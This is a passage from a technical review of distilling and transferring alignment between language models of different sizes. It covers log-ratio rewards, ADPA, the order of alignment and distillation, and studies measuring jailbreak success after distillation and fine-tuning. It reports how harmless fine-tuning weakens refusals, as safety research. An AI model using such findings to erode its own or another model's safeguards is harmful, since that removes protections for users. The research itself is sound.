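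The following example uses invented probabilities for the first word of a reply to a harmful request. The large model tends to begin with "Certainly" and the small one with "Sure". Alignment training raised the large model's probability of refusing from 10% to 55%, a factor of 5.5, and halved its probabilities of "Certainly" and "Sure".

| First word | Large model, unaligned | Large model, aligned | Small model at the start | Small model after copying the aligned model | Small model after applying the ratio |
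|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" | 10% | 55% | 10% | 55% | 55% |
| "Certainly" | 80% | 40% | 10% | 40% | 5% |
| "Sure" | 10% | 5% | 80% | 5% | 40% |

Copying the aligned model and applying the ratio both raise the refusal rate to 55%. Copying also makes the small model say "Certainly" like the large model, instead of "Sure", which doesn't improve safety. Copying requires a KL divergence of 1.35 from the small model's starting point, while applying the ratio requires only 0.63. The smaller change should be easier for a small model with limited capacity to learn, and it preserves more of the model's other abilities.

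A serious weakness of applying the ratio, however, is that it can strengthen a behaviour the small model already shows but can't easily supply one that is missing. If the small model starts with a refusal rate of 0.1%, multiplying by the same ratio raises it to only about 1%, whereas copying would still aim for 55%.

Using the ratio can also transfer behavior that is wrong for the small model. Suppose alignment taught the large model to stop saying "I'm not sure" about facts it knows well. The ratio for "I'm not sure" would then be below 1 on those questions, and applying it would make the small model more confident about facts it doesn't know. Copying the large model has the same problem. Refusing a harmful request should transfer more safely, because whether the request is harmful doesn't depend on what the model knows.

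### Dual-constrained distillation and ADPA

Gao and colleagues tested both approaches in preference training. They first measured how DPO alone affected models of different sizes. On MT-Bench's ten-point scale, DPO raised the score of a 7-billion-parameter model by 0.34 and that of a 1.8-billion-parameter model by 0.07. A 500-million-parameter model's score fell by 0.02, which is effectively no change.

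The first method, dual-constrained knowledge distillation (DCKD), trains a small student model to copy a larger teacher that has been through DPO. The student learns to imitate the preferred responses in the data, with a forward-KL penalty at every token for departing from the teacher. Ordinary distillation would apply this penalty only to the preferred responses, but DCKD also applies it to the rejected ones, so that the student learns how the teacher would continue from a bad beginning. Across three pairs of teacher and student, students trained without the rejected responses won only 38% to 40% of comparisons against those trained with the full method.

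Their second method, advantage-guided distillation for preference alignment (ADPA), uses the difference between two versions of the teacher, one from before DPO and one from after. The student writes a response to each prompt once, before this stage of training. At each position t of that response, every candidate token a then earns a reward equal to the log-ratio, and training minimises

loss = (imitation loss on preferred responses) − γ · Σ_t Σ_a π(a|s_t) · log( π_aligned(a|s_t) / π_unaligned(a|s_t) )

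Here s_t is the prompt and the text so far, and γ sets the strength of the reward. If alignment raised a token's probability from 0.1 to 0.4, its reward is log 4, or about 1.4. ADPA has no KL penalty toward any model, so only the imitation loss limits how much the student changes.

The main experiment used LLaMA-3.1-8B as the teacher and LLaMA-3.2-1B as the student, with about 7,000 preference pairs. The win rates are against the ADPA student, so ADPA scores 50% by definition.

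| Model or method | MT-Bench | Win rate against ADPA | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student before preference training | 3.29 | 25.1% | 40.9 | 6.8 |
| DPO | 3.40 | 33.2% | 45.2 | 6.6 |
| Ordinary distillation | 3.40 | 34.1% | 42.9 | 7.1 |
| Imitating the teacher's responses | 3.74 | 29.7% | 44.1 | 5.8 |
| DCKD | 3.50 | 37.5% | 43.4 | 7.5 |
| ADPA | 3.88 | 50.0% | 48.0 | 5.3 |
| DCKD, then ADPA | 4.02 | 53.8% | 45.9 | 5.2 |
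| Teacher | 6.26 | 81.7% | 57.8 | 48.0 |

ADPA beat every method that uses only one version of the teacher, and combining it with DCKD improved both measures of response quality further. But the best student closed only about a quarter of the gap to its teacher on MT-Bench.

The two quality measures sometimes give different results. Imitating the teacher's responses scored close to ADPA on MT-Bench but won fewer than a third of the direct comparisons. With a 7-billion-parameter student, DCKD scored well above ADPA on MT-Bench (4.96 against 4.53) but won only 32.5% of the comparisons. The win rates are not corrected for length, so part of ADPA's lead could come from longer answers. None of the tests counted refusals of harmful requests.

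The most relevant result for a developer choosing between a whole model and the difference between two models comes from Gao and colleagues, who tested ADPA without the unaligned teacher. They rewarded the student only for choosing tokens to which the aligned teacher gave high probability. With a 7-billion-parameter teacher, the win rate against full ADPA fell from 50.0% to 31.6% for a 500-million-parameter student and to 36.6% for a 1.8-billion-parameter student. With a 13-billion-parameter teacher and a 7-billion-parameter student, it fell only to 46.2%.

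So the unaligned teacher mattered most where the teacher and student differed most in size. This would be expected if the difference between an aligned and an unaligned teacher transfers across sizes better than the aligned teacher's whole distribution does, although three pairs from different model families can't establish a trend. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to ordinary anchoring. A reverse-KL penalty includes a term that discourages the student from putting all its probability on one token. The version without the unaligned teacher lacked that term, so it rewarded the student for always choosing the teacher's most probable token.

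The text on which the teacher gives its signal also matters. When Gao and colleagues used responses written by the teacher instead of the student, the win rate fell to 30.5%, and with the dataset's preferred responses it was 30.6%. They argue that a student should train on text like what it will write in use. But the dataset's rejected responses, which the student hadn't written either, gave 49.1%, almost as good as the student's own. Perhaps the difference between the two teachers is most useful on flawed text, where there is something to correct.

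They also tried using the same log-ratio as the reward in ordinary reinforcement learning, with a KL penalty toward the student's own copy. This is close to the earlier identity, in which anchoring to a larger model amounts to adding a log-ratio reward. The reinforcement learning method won 40.0% of comparisons against ADPA when each token had its own reward, and 27.7% when the whole response got a single reward. This supports the argument that a teacher helps partly by giving more detailed feedback, though the training methods also differed in other ways.

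### From a small model to a larger one

In 2026, researchers applied the same idea in the opposite direction, to improve a large model using smaller ones. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* builds an artificial teacher from three models:

π_T ∝ π_0 · ( π_after / π_before )^α

π_0 is the student's own starting copy, and the other two are a small model before and after reinforcement learning. The student then learns from this artificial teacher by ordinary on-policy distillation. The exponent α sets how strongly the difference applies. This is equivalent to using the log-ratio as a reward with a KL penalty of strength 1/α toward the student's own copy, so unlike ADPA it has a built-in anchor.

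The 8-billion-parameter student initially averaged 17.0 on four mathematics benchmarks. Reinforcement learning had raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average from 14.9 to 48.8. The student reached 46.5 by copying that smaller model and 51.8 by learning from the difference reinforcement learning had made to it. In programming, learning from the difference also beat copying, 60.9 to 58.7, but the student stayed slightly below the smaller model's 61.5.

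When the two students were trained on mathematics alone, copying lowered the score on an instruction-following test from 26.3 to 25.9, while using the difference raised it to 27.0. The changes are small, but they go in the direction one would expect if copying also passes on the small model's limitations.

The difference between the two models need not come from reinforcement learning. Two ordinary models of 4 billion and 0.6 billion parameters, both weaker than the student, still raised its mathematics average from 17.0 to 23.0. The risk is that the student learns whatever separates the two models. If the aligned and unaligned versions of a teacher also differ in the length or style of their answers, the student will learn that too.

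The paper offers some evidence about why such a difference transfers well between models. Of the 1% of tokens that reinforcement learning had strengthened most in the small model, 15.7% were for planning a solution, compared with 8.6% of all tokens, and 24.0% were for carrying out its steps, compared with 40.7% of all tokens. So the difference was weighted towards how to organise a solution rather than particular calculations, and a model of another size may be able to apply that guidance with the knowledge it already has.

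*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses a similar log-ratio as a reward on the student's own text, and reports that it transfers across model families as well as sizes. Both papers tested reasoning, and both transferred from small models to large ones. The evidence on using a large reference model to train a smaller one comes from Gao and colleagues' preference experiments and Yang and colleagues' work on mathematics and programming.

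### How far can a developer push the difference?

A ratio has little effect on a behaviour that the small model rarely shows, but raising it to a power strengthens the effect. In the refusal example, a small model that starts with a refusal rate of 0.1% reaches about 1% with the plain ratio, 11% with its square and 57% with its cube. However, the exponent also magnifies every other difference between the two versions of the teacher, including those that are mostly noise.

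ADPA is especially vulnerable to this problem because its reward depends only on the ratio, no matter how improbable the token is. A token whose probability rose from 0.00001 to 0.001 during alignment gets a reward of 4.6, more than three times that of a token that rose from 0.1 to 0.4, even though the aligned teacher would almost never choose it. The imitation loss discourages such choices, and Gao and colleagues reduce the risk further by using only the aligned teacher's 50 most probable tokens at each position. With a 1.8-billion-parameter student, scores from a separate reward model still began to fall once γ went above 3.

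In the weak-to-strong experiments, scores on most benchmarks also rose and then fell as α increased. The researchers chose α = 1 for mathematics and 0.75 for programming. They suggest that a larger value moves the artificial teacher too far from what the student would write. These exponents are comparable to the log-ratio weights in Yang and colleagues' experiments, where too large a weight also did harm. ADPA's γ is on a different scale because it is weighed against an imitation loss.

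*Adding Alignment Control to Language Models* (2025) shows how the limit can vary between models. Zhu, Zhang and Wang applied DPO to a single added layer, so one model could produce both aligned and unaligned probabilities, and scaled the difference between them by a factor λ when generating text. A λ of 0 gives the unaligned model and 1 gives the aligned one, and they tested values up to 2.

On length-corrected AlpacaEval 2, the 1.5-billion-parameter model did best at a λ of 1 and worse at higher values. Models of 3 and 8 billion parameters did best at 1.5, and a 7-billion-parameter model did best at 2. The smallest model had the least to gain from exaggerating its alignment, though the four models came from two families and Zhu and colleagues tested only a few values of λ.

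Raising λ from 0 to 2 improved the 7-billion-parameter model's scores on some benchmarks and lowered them on others. Its AlpacaEval score rose from 5.4 to 31.0 and its TruthfulQA score from 56.4 to 61.1. But its accuracy on GSM8K's school mathematics problems fell from 82.2% to 65.5%, and its rating for the second turn of MT-Bench conversations fell from 7.0 to 5.6. Choosing λ by AlpacaEval alone would have selected the setting with the lowest GSM8K and second-turn MT-Bench scores.

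## Should a model be aligned before or after it is shrunk?

Developers commonly distil a large model into a small one and then align the small one. If they use a copy of the small model as the reference for preference training, the reference lacks whatever distillation removed. In *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, Cha and Cho argue that this is a reason to align the large model first and distil it afterwards.

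Cha and Cho start from the claim that distillation keeps a model's common behaviours and drops rare ones. Some of the dropped behaviours may be ones people want, such as a warning about a dangerous combination of drugs. In reinforcement learning, the small model learns only from replies it writes itself, so if it almost never writes the warning, the reward can rarely reinforce it. They call this the sampling trap. Even when the warning turns up, the reference model gives it almost no probability, so the KL penalty rises steeply as the small model writes it more often. They call this the learning trap.

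The larger model still gives the warning often enough for the reward to reinforce it. Once alignment has made the warning common, distillation should keep it. By the same reasoning, aligning first does not protect a behaviour that is still rare after alignment.

### Does distillation drop rare behaviours?

The evidence for this comes from an earlier paper. Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Knowledge Distillation Works in Generative Models*, treated a 1.7-billion-parameter model called SmolLM2 as the true source of text. They trained a 360-million-parameter teacher on 10 million of its texts, had the teacher write another 10 million, and trained a 135-million-parameter student on those. Then they measured two things:

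recall = average of log q(x) over texts x written by the 1.7B model

precision = average of log p(x) over texts x written by the student

Here q(x) is the student's probability for a text and p(x) is the original 1.7B model's. Recall is high if the student gives reasonable probability to everything the original writes. It equals the negative forward KL from the original to the student, plus a constant. Precision is high if the student writes only text that is probable under the original, even if it repeats the same few things.

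They also lowered the teacher's sampling temperature, which makes it choose its most probable tokens more often.

| Source of the student's training text | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| The 1.7B model itself | −5.60 | −4.01 |
| Teacher at temperature 1.0 | −4.52 | −4.05 |
| Teacher at temperature 0.95 | −3.73 | −4.09 |
| Teacher at temperature 0.875 | −2.24 | −4.24 |
| Teacher at temperature 0.8 | −0.79 | −4.35 |

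At a temperature of 1.0, recall fell by only 0.03, about a tenth of the loss at 0.8. Most of the loss at 0.8 therefore came from conservative sampling, which a developer can avoid by giving up some precision.

Average recall is also insensitive to rare behaviours. If one text in a thousand shows a behaviour and the student makes those texts a thousand times less probable, the average falls by at most 0.007.

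Distillation can even help with rare cases. *Preserving rare-item recall under a storage budget* (2026) tested it on recommender systems, which suggest items such as books or films. Distillation raised the small model's recall of rare items in four of seven combinations of dataset and model, and lowered it in the other three. It helped where a small model trained without a teacher reached 46% to 70% of the teacher's recall, and hurt where that model reached at least 96%. Recommender systems are very different from chat assistants, but the result makes sense, because a teacher that has rare behaviours can pass them on to a student that would otherwise lack them.

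### How hard is it to bring a behaviour back?

Cha and Cho point out that the penalty on a reply grows without limit as the reference's probability for it approaches zero. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) proves that if the reference never succeeds at a task, the best policy under the penalty is the reference itself. Tiny probabilities can also cause problems in some settings. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) studied policies that draw continuous actions from a bell curve, where probability falls very quickly away from the centre, and found that learning was slow and unstable.

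But a language model gives every token some probability, and the reward needed to restore a behaviour grows only with the logarithm of its rarity. Suppose the reference shows a behaviour in one reply out of a million. Raising it to even odds means multiplying its odds by a million, so its reward must exceed that of other replies by β·ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8β, under the formula for the best policy. The difference is 1.4 points at a β of 0.1 and 13.8 points at a β of 1.

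Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, express the same formula in terms of people's choices. If a share α of people prefer reply a to reply b, the best policy satisfies

π*(a) / π*(b) = π_ref(a) / π_ref(b) · ( α / (1 − α) )^(1/β)

If 80% of people prefer a, then α/(1 − α) is 4. A β of 0.1 multiplies the reference's odds by 4¹⁰, or about a million, which is enough to raise the lost behaviour from one in a million to even odds. A β of 1 only quadruples them, to four in a million. So the learning trap is weak at the low values of β that many developers use and severe at high ones. Cha and Cho used a β of 0.7 for their language models, where restoring such a behaviour would take 9.7 points of reward, but their reinforcement-learning reward could not exceed 8.5.

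The sampling trap is harder to dismiss, because the formula describes the best policy but not whether training will find it. In Cha and Cho's on-policy DPO run, the current policy wrote fresh replies in every round, for a total of 256,000. A one-in-a-million behaviour has about a 23% chance of appearing at least once in that many replies, unless it becomes more probable during training. A one-in-ten-thousand behaviour would appear about 26 times.

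Ordinary DPO uses existing pairs of replies, so the small model doesn't have to produce the missing behaviour itself. Cha and Cho argue that the learning trap still applies, because the gradient vanishes when the reference gives the preferred reply very little probability. That is true only if the policy already gives the two replies about equal probability. DPO normally starts from a copy of the reference, so every pair starts with a gradient weight of 0.5.

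Later in training, a pair can lose its influence while the policy still ranks it wrongly. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) call this premature satisfaction in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*. Suppose the preferred reply starts out a million times less probable than the rejected one. By the time the policy gives them equal probability, the pair's weight has fallen to 0.20 at a β of 0.1, and to about one in a million at a β of 1.

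Preference-tuned models often seem to rank replies wrongly. Chen and colleagues tested four such models of about 7 billion parameters and found that they gave the preferred reply the higher probability in only 40% to 42% of pairs, or 53% to 54% after adjusting for length. They also found that DPO rarely reverses a wrong ranking. With perfect optimisation, the unadjusted figure would typically have been above 90%, so much of the failure comes from the training rather than the policy it aims for.

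This problem is not specific to distilled models. Yuan and colleagues found that even an 8-billion-parameter reference that had already undergone preference training favoured the worse reply in about 45% of pairs. Distillation can add more such pairs, but a developer who aligns the model before shrinking it will still face the problem.

Another remedy keeps the order of alignment and shrinking unchanged. Yuan and colleagues treat the reference as neutral whenever it favours the worse reply, by replacing Δ_ref with max(0, Δ_ref) in the DPO loss. In an otherwise identical run with Llama 3 8B, this raised the share of correctly ranked pairs from 55.9% to 60.4%, and the resulting model won 56% of direct comparisons with the DPO model. But if the label is wrong and the reference is right, the change pushes the policy harder towards the mistake.

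### The two orders compared

Cha and Cho first compared the two orders on a toy problem in which they could count the behaviours. The true distribution was eight clusters of points on a plane. The larger model had six clusters and the small one had either three or four. The reward was highest at the centre of one chosen cluster. They ran each setting 20 times, using DPO and two reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and the simpler GRPO.

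They then repeated the comparison with SmolLM2 models, running each condition three times. The 1.7-billion-parameter model again served as the truth, the larger model had 360 million parameters, and the small one had 135 million. The reward depended on how probable a text was under a separate target model. Target precision, the main measure besides reward, is the average log-probability of the final model's output under the target distribution.

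| Experiment | Order with higher reward and target precision | Order with higher recall |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters, PPO, GRPO and on-policy DPO | Align first | Varied with the settings |
| Clusters, DPO on fixed pairs | Align first | Align first |
| SmolLM2, PPO | Align first | Align first |
| SmolLM2, on-policy DPO | Align first | Distil first, by a little |

Aligning first also gave more consistent results across runs, except with fixed pairs, where the two orders varied about equally. Longer training did not fix the distil-first models' failure on the clusters. Under PPO with a β of 1 or more, they sometimes had the higher recall, but their target precision fell sharply because they had spread their probability widely without finding the target. Distilling first kept more recall in one SmolLM2 case, which Cha and Cho attribute to the align-first order's final distillation step, which gives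 up some recall for precision. A developer could adjust that trade-off by changing the sampling temperature.

Aligning first is consistently better, but it is less clear that the two traps explain why. Before any alignment on the clusters, the larger model produced slightly more than twice as many points in the highest-reward region as the three-cluster model. A reward of only 0.7β is enough to offset a twofold difference, and the rewards went up to 10, so at low β the penalty looks far too small to cause a lasting gap. The larger model's extra clusters may matter more, since it can move one to the target and still cover most of the rest.

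A bigger problem with the SmolLM2 experiment is that its target wasn't rare. Cha and Cho trained the target model on the 360-million-parameter model's output at a temperature of 0.8, so the target favours that model's most typical text, which distillation should preserve. Aligning first earned a higher score, but the experiment doesn't test whether it preserves a rare behaviour.

There are at least two other explanations. The first is that the 360-million-parameter model may be better at learning from the reward, since under PPO it beat the finished distil-first model even before it was distilled. The second is that the final distillation step favours typical text, which is what the reward measures. A cleaner test would align two 135-million-parameter models, one distilled and one trained directly on the original text, so that the models differed in recall but not in size.

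Cha and Cho acknowledge that their models were small, that their reward contained no noise and that every text started from the same prompt, "The". The larger model was also less than three times the size of the small one, and nobody counted refusals or honest answers. In the abstract they presented at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, Cha and Cho replaced the phrase "rare yet desirable behaviors" with a reference to specific capabilities that distillation removed, which is closer to what the cluster experiment tested.

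### What developers do

Later work offers only indirect evidence about which order is better, and some of it suggests that distilling first can work well. *Hybrid Policy Distillation for LLMs* (2026) prepared a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model in three ways and then applied DPO to each version. The scores are length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where the teacher scored 18.5.

| Preparation | Before DPO | After DPO |
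|---|---|---|
| Imitating example answers | 10.1 | 10.4 |
| Reverse-KL distillation | 11.1 | 15.5 |
| The paper's hybrid distillation | 13.8 | 17.7 |

DPO added about 4 points to each distilled model and almost nothing to the other one. If distillation usually made models hard to align, DPO should have helped the distilled models less than the other one. The paper attributes its method's success to keeping the student's entropy from collapsing, which fits Cha and Cho's view that a reference needs broad coverage. However, the experiment compares ways of preparing a model, not aligning it before shrinking with aligning it after, and AlpacaEval measures general helpfulness, which is not a rare behaviour.

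Companies that release small models still shrink them before their final alignment. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026) describes a Polish-language model that its developers cut from 11 billion to 7.35 billion parameters, using distillation to recover lost performance. They then fine-tuned it on about 20 million instructions and dialogues, applied a variant of DPO and finished with reinforcement learning. They had used the same procedure for the original model.

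Mistral AI's *Ministral 3* (2026) combines the two orders. Mistral pruned a 24-billion-parameter base model to 14, 8 and 3 billion parameters, using distillation to repair each smaller model. It then fine-tuned these models to match the probabilities of a stronger model, Mistral Medium 3, and gave each one its own preference training on fresh replies. Mistral found that a teacher with preference training produced better students than one that had only imitated example answers, and that the advantage remained after the students' own preference training. This supports aligning the larger model first, but also suggests aligning the small model again afterwards.

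Distillation also helped Mistral's smallest reasoning model, which has 3 billion parameters. Ordinary fine-tuning had left it wordy and repetitive, and some of its answers never ended. Training it to match a larger reasoning model's probabilities reduced the problem and stabilised the reinforcement learning that followed.

Another option is to use an aligned larger model as a teacher during the small model's preference training, as Gao and colleagues did with ADPA. *Preference Distillation via Value based Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Ko and colleagues, 2025) adds a reward based on the teacher's estimate of how well a partly written reply will turn out. The reward is designed to leave DPO's best policy unchanged, but it still improved results across several model sizes. The gain must therefore come from easier training rather than a better target, which again suggests that small models often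 fall short of what the objective allows.

Anchoring a distilled model to a larger, aligned one should weaken the learning trap, because the reference model would then give the missing behaviour a substantial probability. The sampling trap would remain, since the small model would still generate its own training text, so a developer would probably first have to fine-tune the small model on the larger model's examples of the behaviour. Cha and Cho did not test this arrangement.

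## Do refusals and other safety behaviours survive the transfer?

Several studies from 2026 measure how often a distilled model complies with harmful requests, which the experiments on mathematics and general helpfulness did not. The results depend heavily on which model writes the training text. Students trained on a safer model's answers sometimes became less safe than before, while students that wrote their own text and had a safe teacher score it usually became safer. Nearly all of these studies use distillation without a separate reward, and most use teachers of about the student's size.

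### Copying a safer model's answers

*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to make small assistants refuse harmful requests more reliably in many languages. The researchers gave about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages to o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, and fine-tuned three student models on its answers. They then tested the students on 3,150 other harmful prompts, and GPT-4o judged the responses. o1-mini complied with 3.1% of these test prompts. The table gives the students' attack success rates.

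| Student | Before | After copying all the answers | After copying only plain refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |

All three students became easier to misuse after copying the full set of answers from a safer model. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the training with other random seeds, the effect held for Gemma and Qwen but not for Llama, although Llama gave fewer safe answers and more garbled or irrelevant ones. Larger students also became easier to misuse. The rate rose by 8.4 percentage points for a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, 6.8 for a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model and 0.9 for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

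Zhang and colleagues offer three explanations. First, o1-mini often discusses a sensitive topic carefully and leaves out the dangerous details, and a student may learn to engage with such requests without learning to leave those details out. A model that sorted the answers put 33% in this category and classed 57% as plain refusals. Second, the students may amplify the teacher's rare mistakes as they learn from them. Third, the students may have forgotten some of their original safety training, because they learned what a refusal looks like without the reasoning behind it.

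The last column of the table helps to choose between these explanations. Llama and Qwen became safer than they were at the start when they copied only plain refusals, so the other answers seem to have caused much of the damage. But Gemma's rate still more than doubled. If the sorting was accurate, Gemma's training text contained no careful discussions or unsafe answers, so only forgetting can explain this part of the loss. The students' scores on GSM8K's school mathematics problems also fell by 4 to 9 points after either kind of training, which again suggests forgetting.

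The improvement in Llama and Qwen may be smaller than it looks. Zhang and colleagues did not count how many harmless requests the students refused, and a model trained only on plain refusals could easily start refusing too many of them. These students also had less training overall, because plain refusals made up little more than half of the data.

A more basic problem is that the fine-tuned student is compared only with its original version. To learn whether the teacher is the cause, researchers would have to fine-tune the same student on the same prompts with safe answers from another source, such as people or the student itself.

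### Distillation, or any fine-tuning?

Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) ran a control of this kind, though for harmless tasks, in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*. They trained three small, already aligned assistants on about 15,000 ordinary instructions. In the distillation runs, half of the loss came from imitating example answers and half from a forward KL toward a larger assistant of the same family. In the control runs, the small assistants only imitated the example answers.

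They also varied the chat template, the special markers that show where each speaker's turn begins. Some students trained on text with these markers and others on plain text. All the tests in the table used the template, as a finished product normally would. Each cell gives the attack success rates on two sets of harmful requests, first SORRY-Bench and then HarmBench.

| Student (teacher) | Before | Fine-tuned, plain text | Distilled, plain text | Fine-tuned, template | Distilled, template |
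|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B (8B) | 26.7 / 12.2 | 27.1 / 12.2 | 27.4 / 29.8 | 28.7 / 22.5 | 30.9 / 39.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B (9B) | 16.0 / 11.6 | 28.7 / 20.4 | 19.2 / 14.3 | 53.2 / 13.3 | 51.4 / 19.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B (7B) | 36.3 / 17.7 | 35.2 / 17.8 | 34.9 / 17.8 | 41.7 / 31.9 | 41.0 / 30.8 |

Distillation with the template raised all six rates, even though nothing in the training data was harmful. Gemma's rate on SORRY-Bench more than tripled. But fine-tuning without a teacher did about as much damage in most cases, and it raised Gemma's SORRY-Bench rate slightly more. Distillation was clearly worse for Llama on HarmBench, by about 17 points in either format, and somewhat worse for Gemma on HarmBench with the template. On plain text, the distilled Gemma was safer than the Gemma fine-tuned without a teacher.

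Most of the loss seems to come from fine-tuning itself. Earlier research found that fine-tuning an aligned model on harmless data can weaken its refusals, and adding a teacher does not reliably prevent or worsen this. Llama's result on HarmBench is the main exception, and the paper does not explain it.

Training on plain text preserved refusals better but taught the students less. Gemma's answers scored 23.6 for similarity to reference answers after distillation on plain text, against 30.2 with the template. An equal mix of the two raised the score to 29.6, but Gemma then complied with 38.9% of SORRY-Bench requests.

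The advantage of plain text also depends on how users format their prompts. When Budathoki and colleagues removed the template from the test prompts, the students distilled on plain text complied on SORRY-Bench 13 to 21 points more often than the original models did in the same format. So training had weakened their refusals, but mostly in the format used for training. A company might still benefit from distilling on plain text if it controls the format of every prompt, but not if it publishes the model's parameters, because users can then leave out the template.

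Budathoki and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that the student's template causes most of the damage. When only the teacher or only the student used the template, attack success rates rose by less than 3 points for both Llama and Gemma. The large increases came when both models used the same format, including a rise of nearly 18 points on HarmBench for Llama when both used plain text. Mismatched formats may simply have made the distillation less effective.

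### Safety that survives later training

Small models are often fine-tuned again after alignment, for instance when a customer adapts one to a particular job. If harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals, a safety test on the newly aligned model isn't enough. Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, therefore measured attack success before and after fine-tuning on GSM8K.

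The teacher was SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model with safety built into its pretraining. Its developers had rewritten moderately unsafe web pages in safer terms and turned the worst ones into refusals or educational articles. The student was SmolLM2, an ordinary model of the same size. It generated continuations of up to 256 tokens for prompts from the safety material, and a reverse-KL loss trained it to match the teacher's probabilities for the student's 16 most probable next tokens. This loss had a weight of 0.7, and imitation of ordinary instruction and safety examples had a weight of 0.3. The undistilled student also trained on those examples.

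The table gives the average attack success rate on four sets of harmful requests and the average accuracy on four tests of knowledge, common sense and mathematics.

| Model | Attack success before the maths training | Attack success after it | General accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student without distillation | 2.58% | 14.16% | 48.0% |
| Student, on-policy, ordinarily aligned teacher | 1.78% | 15.82% | 48.1% |
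| Student, off-policy, safety-pretrained teacher | 0.31% | 15.47% | 46.5% |
| Student, on-policy, safety-pretrained teacher | 0.16% | 5.16% | 48.2% |
| The safety-pretrained model itself | 0.16% | 0.80% | 27.4% |

Every model looked safe before the mathematics training, so testing only at that point would have given a developer little reason to prefer one over another. After the training, the student that had learned on-policy from the safety-pretrained teacher complied about a third as often as the other students, and it was the safest student on each of the four sets of requests. The differences among the other three are too small to rank them.

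These controls are better than those in the copying experiment. The undistilled student received the same examples, so they can't explain the difference. An ordinarily aligned teacher gave no protection, so on-policy distillation alone isn't enough. The teacher must also provide something that the student's own training lacks. The results of the mathematics experiments were consistent with this.

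The comparison with off-policy distillation is harder to interpret, because that run used teacher-written text and also switched from reverse to forward KL. Shang and colleagues have separate evidence that the source of the text matters. At points where the original student would have written a harmful word, on-policy training lowered the probability of such words far more than off-policy training did, and nearly as much as in the safety-pretrained model. A safe teacher's text rarely reaches those points, so training only on that text gives the student few examples of how to recover from them.

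The student also avoided the teacher's main weakness, poor general ability, and the ordinary examples seem to have helped. In a test with a 3-billion-parameter student, removing them lowered general accuracy from 51.1% to 47.4%. Without them, the later mathematics training also raised attack success by 13.5 points instead of 9.9.

Distillation protected the student less as the share of harmful training data grew. Shang and colleagues replaced part of the mathematics data with harmful questions and answers, then tested the models on a different set of harmful requests. With no harmful data, the distilled student complied with 21.4% of the requests and the undistilled one with 38.4%. With 10% harmful data, the rates were 51.0% and 57.4%. At 20% or more, the distilled student had lost its advantage, while the safety-pretrained model still complied with only 23.2% of requests at 20%. The student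 had learned some resistance to accidental damage, but much less of the teacher's resistance to deliberate misuse.

In a smaller experiment, the same text-only teacher trained a 3-billion-parameter model that also reads images. Later fine-tuning on science questions raised the success rate of attacks on the model from 0% to 8.8%, compared with 33.3% for a version that had only ordinary safety training.

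The other experiment used a teacher whose developers had filtered hazardous biology out of its pretraining data. A 7-billion-parameter student learned from this teacher to do badly on questions about that subject, and its accuracy on them barely changed after mathematics training, from 31.3% to 32.0%. With a common method for removing knowledge from a finished model, accuracy rose from 28.1% to 36.3%, so some of the knowledge had come back. The distilled student was more stable but had lower general accuracy (51.4% against 56.9%).

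### Matching models that split text differently

A token-by-token KL penalty normally needs a shared vocabulary, but each model family usually has its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. One tokenizer may keep "cannot" as a single token while another splits it into "can" and "not". From that word on, tokens at the same position in the two sequences no longer cover the same text.

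Universal Logit Distillation (ULD) pairs tokens by position, sorts each model's probabilities from highest to lowest, and adds up the differences between entries of the same rank. The result doesn't depend on which token each probability belongs to. Suppose the teacher gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.9 and "Sure" 0.1, and the student does the reverse. Both sorted lists are 0.9, 0.1, so the ULD distance is zero, even though one model usually refuses and the other usually complies.

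General On-policy Logit Distillation (GOLD) first groups the student's and teacher's tokens so that each pair of groups covers the same text. It multiplies the probabilities within a group, so if a student gives "can" 0.5 and then "not" 0.8, "cannot" gets 0.4. Next, it matches tokens spelled the same in both vocabularies and compares their probabilities with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL. In the example with "Sorry" and "Sure", this divergence is 0.37, so training now has a difference to correct. GOLD uses the ULD distance only for tokens without a match.

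Shang and colleagues used both methods to train Llama students, with the 1.7-billion-parameter SafeLM as the teacher. After the mathematics training, the 3-billion-parameter student complied with 18.7% of harmful requests without distillation, 23.6% with ULD and 11.6% with GOLD. The 8-billion-parameter student complied with 16.7% without distillation and 11.9% with GOLD. GOLD lowered the larger student's compliance on three of the four sets of requests but raised it from 15% to 18% on the fourth.

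GOLD clearly helped the Llama students, but they ended up more than twice as easy to misuse as the SmolLM2 student. They differ from the teacher in size, family and tokenizer, so the experiment can't show which of these differences weakened the transfer.

In all of these language-model experiments, the safety-pretrained teacher was no larger than its student, and the 8-billion-parameter student was nearly five times the teacher's size. This is good evidence that a teacher does not need to be large to pass on safety, but the experiments did not test whether anchoring a small model to a much larger one makes it safer, as is usually hoped.

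None of the studies described here is known to have tested safety transfer from a teacher at least ten times larger than the student. The largest ratio Budathoki and colleagues tested was about 4.5. Zhang and colleagues used o1-mini as a teacher, but its size isn't public, and they could copy only its text because OpenAI does not provide its token probabilities. They mention a study, then under review, in which matching a teacher's probabilities harmed safety even more than copying its answers.

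### When the teacher is the same model

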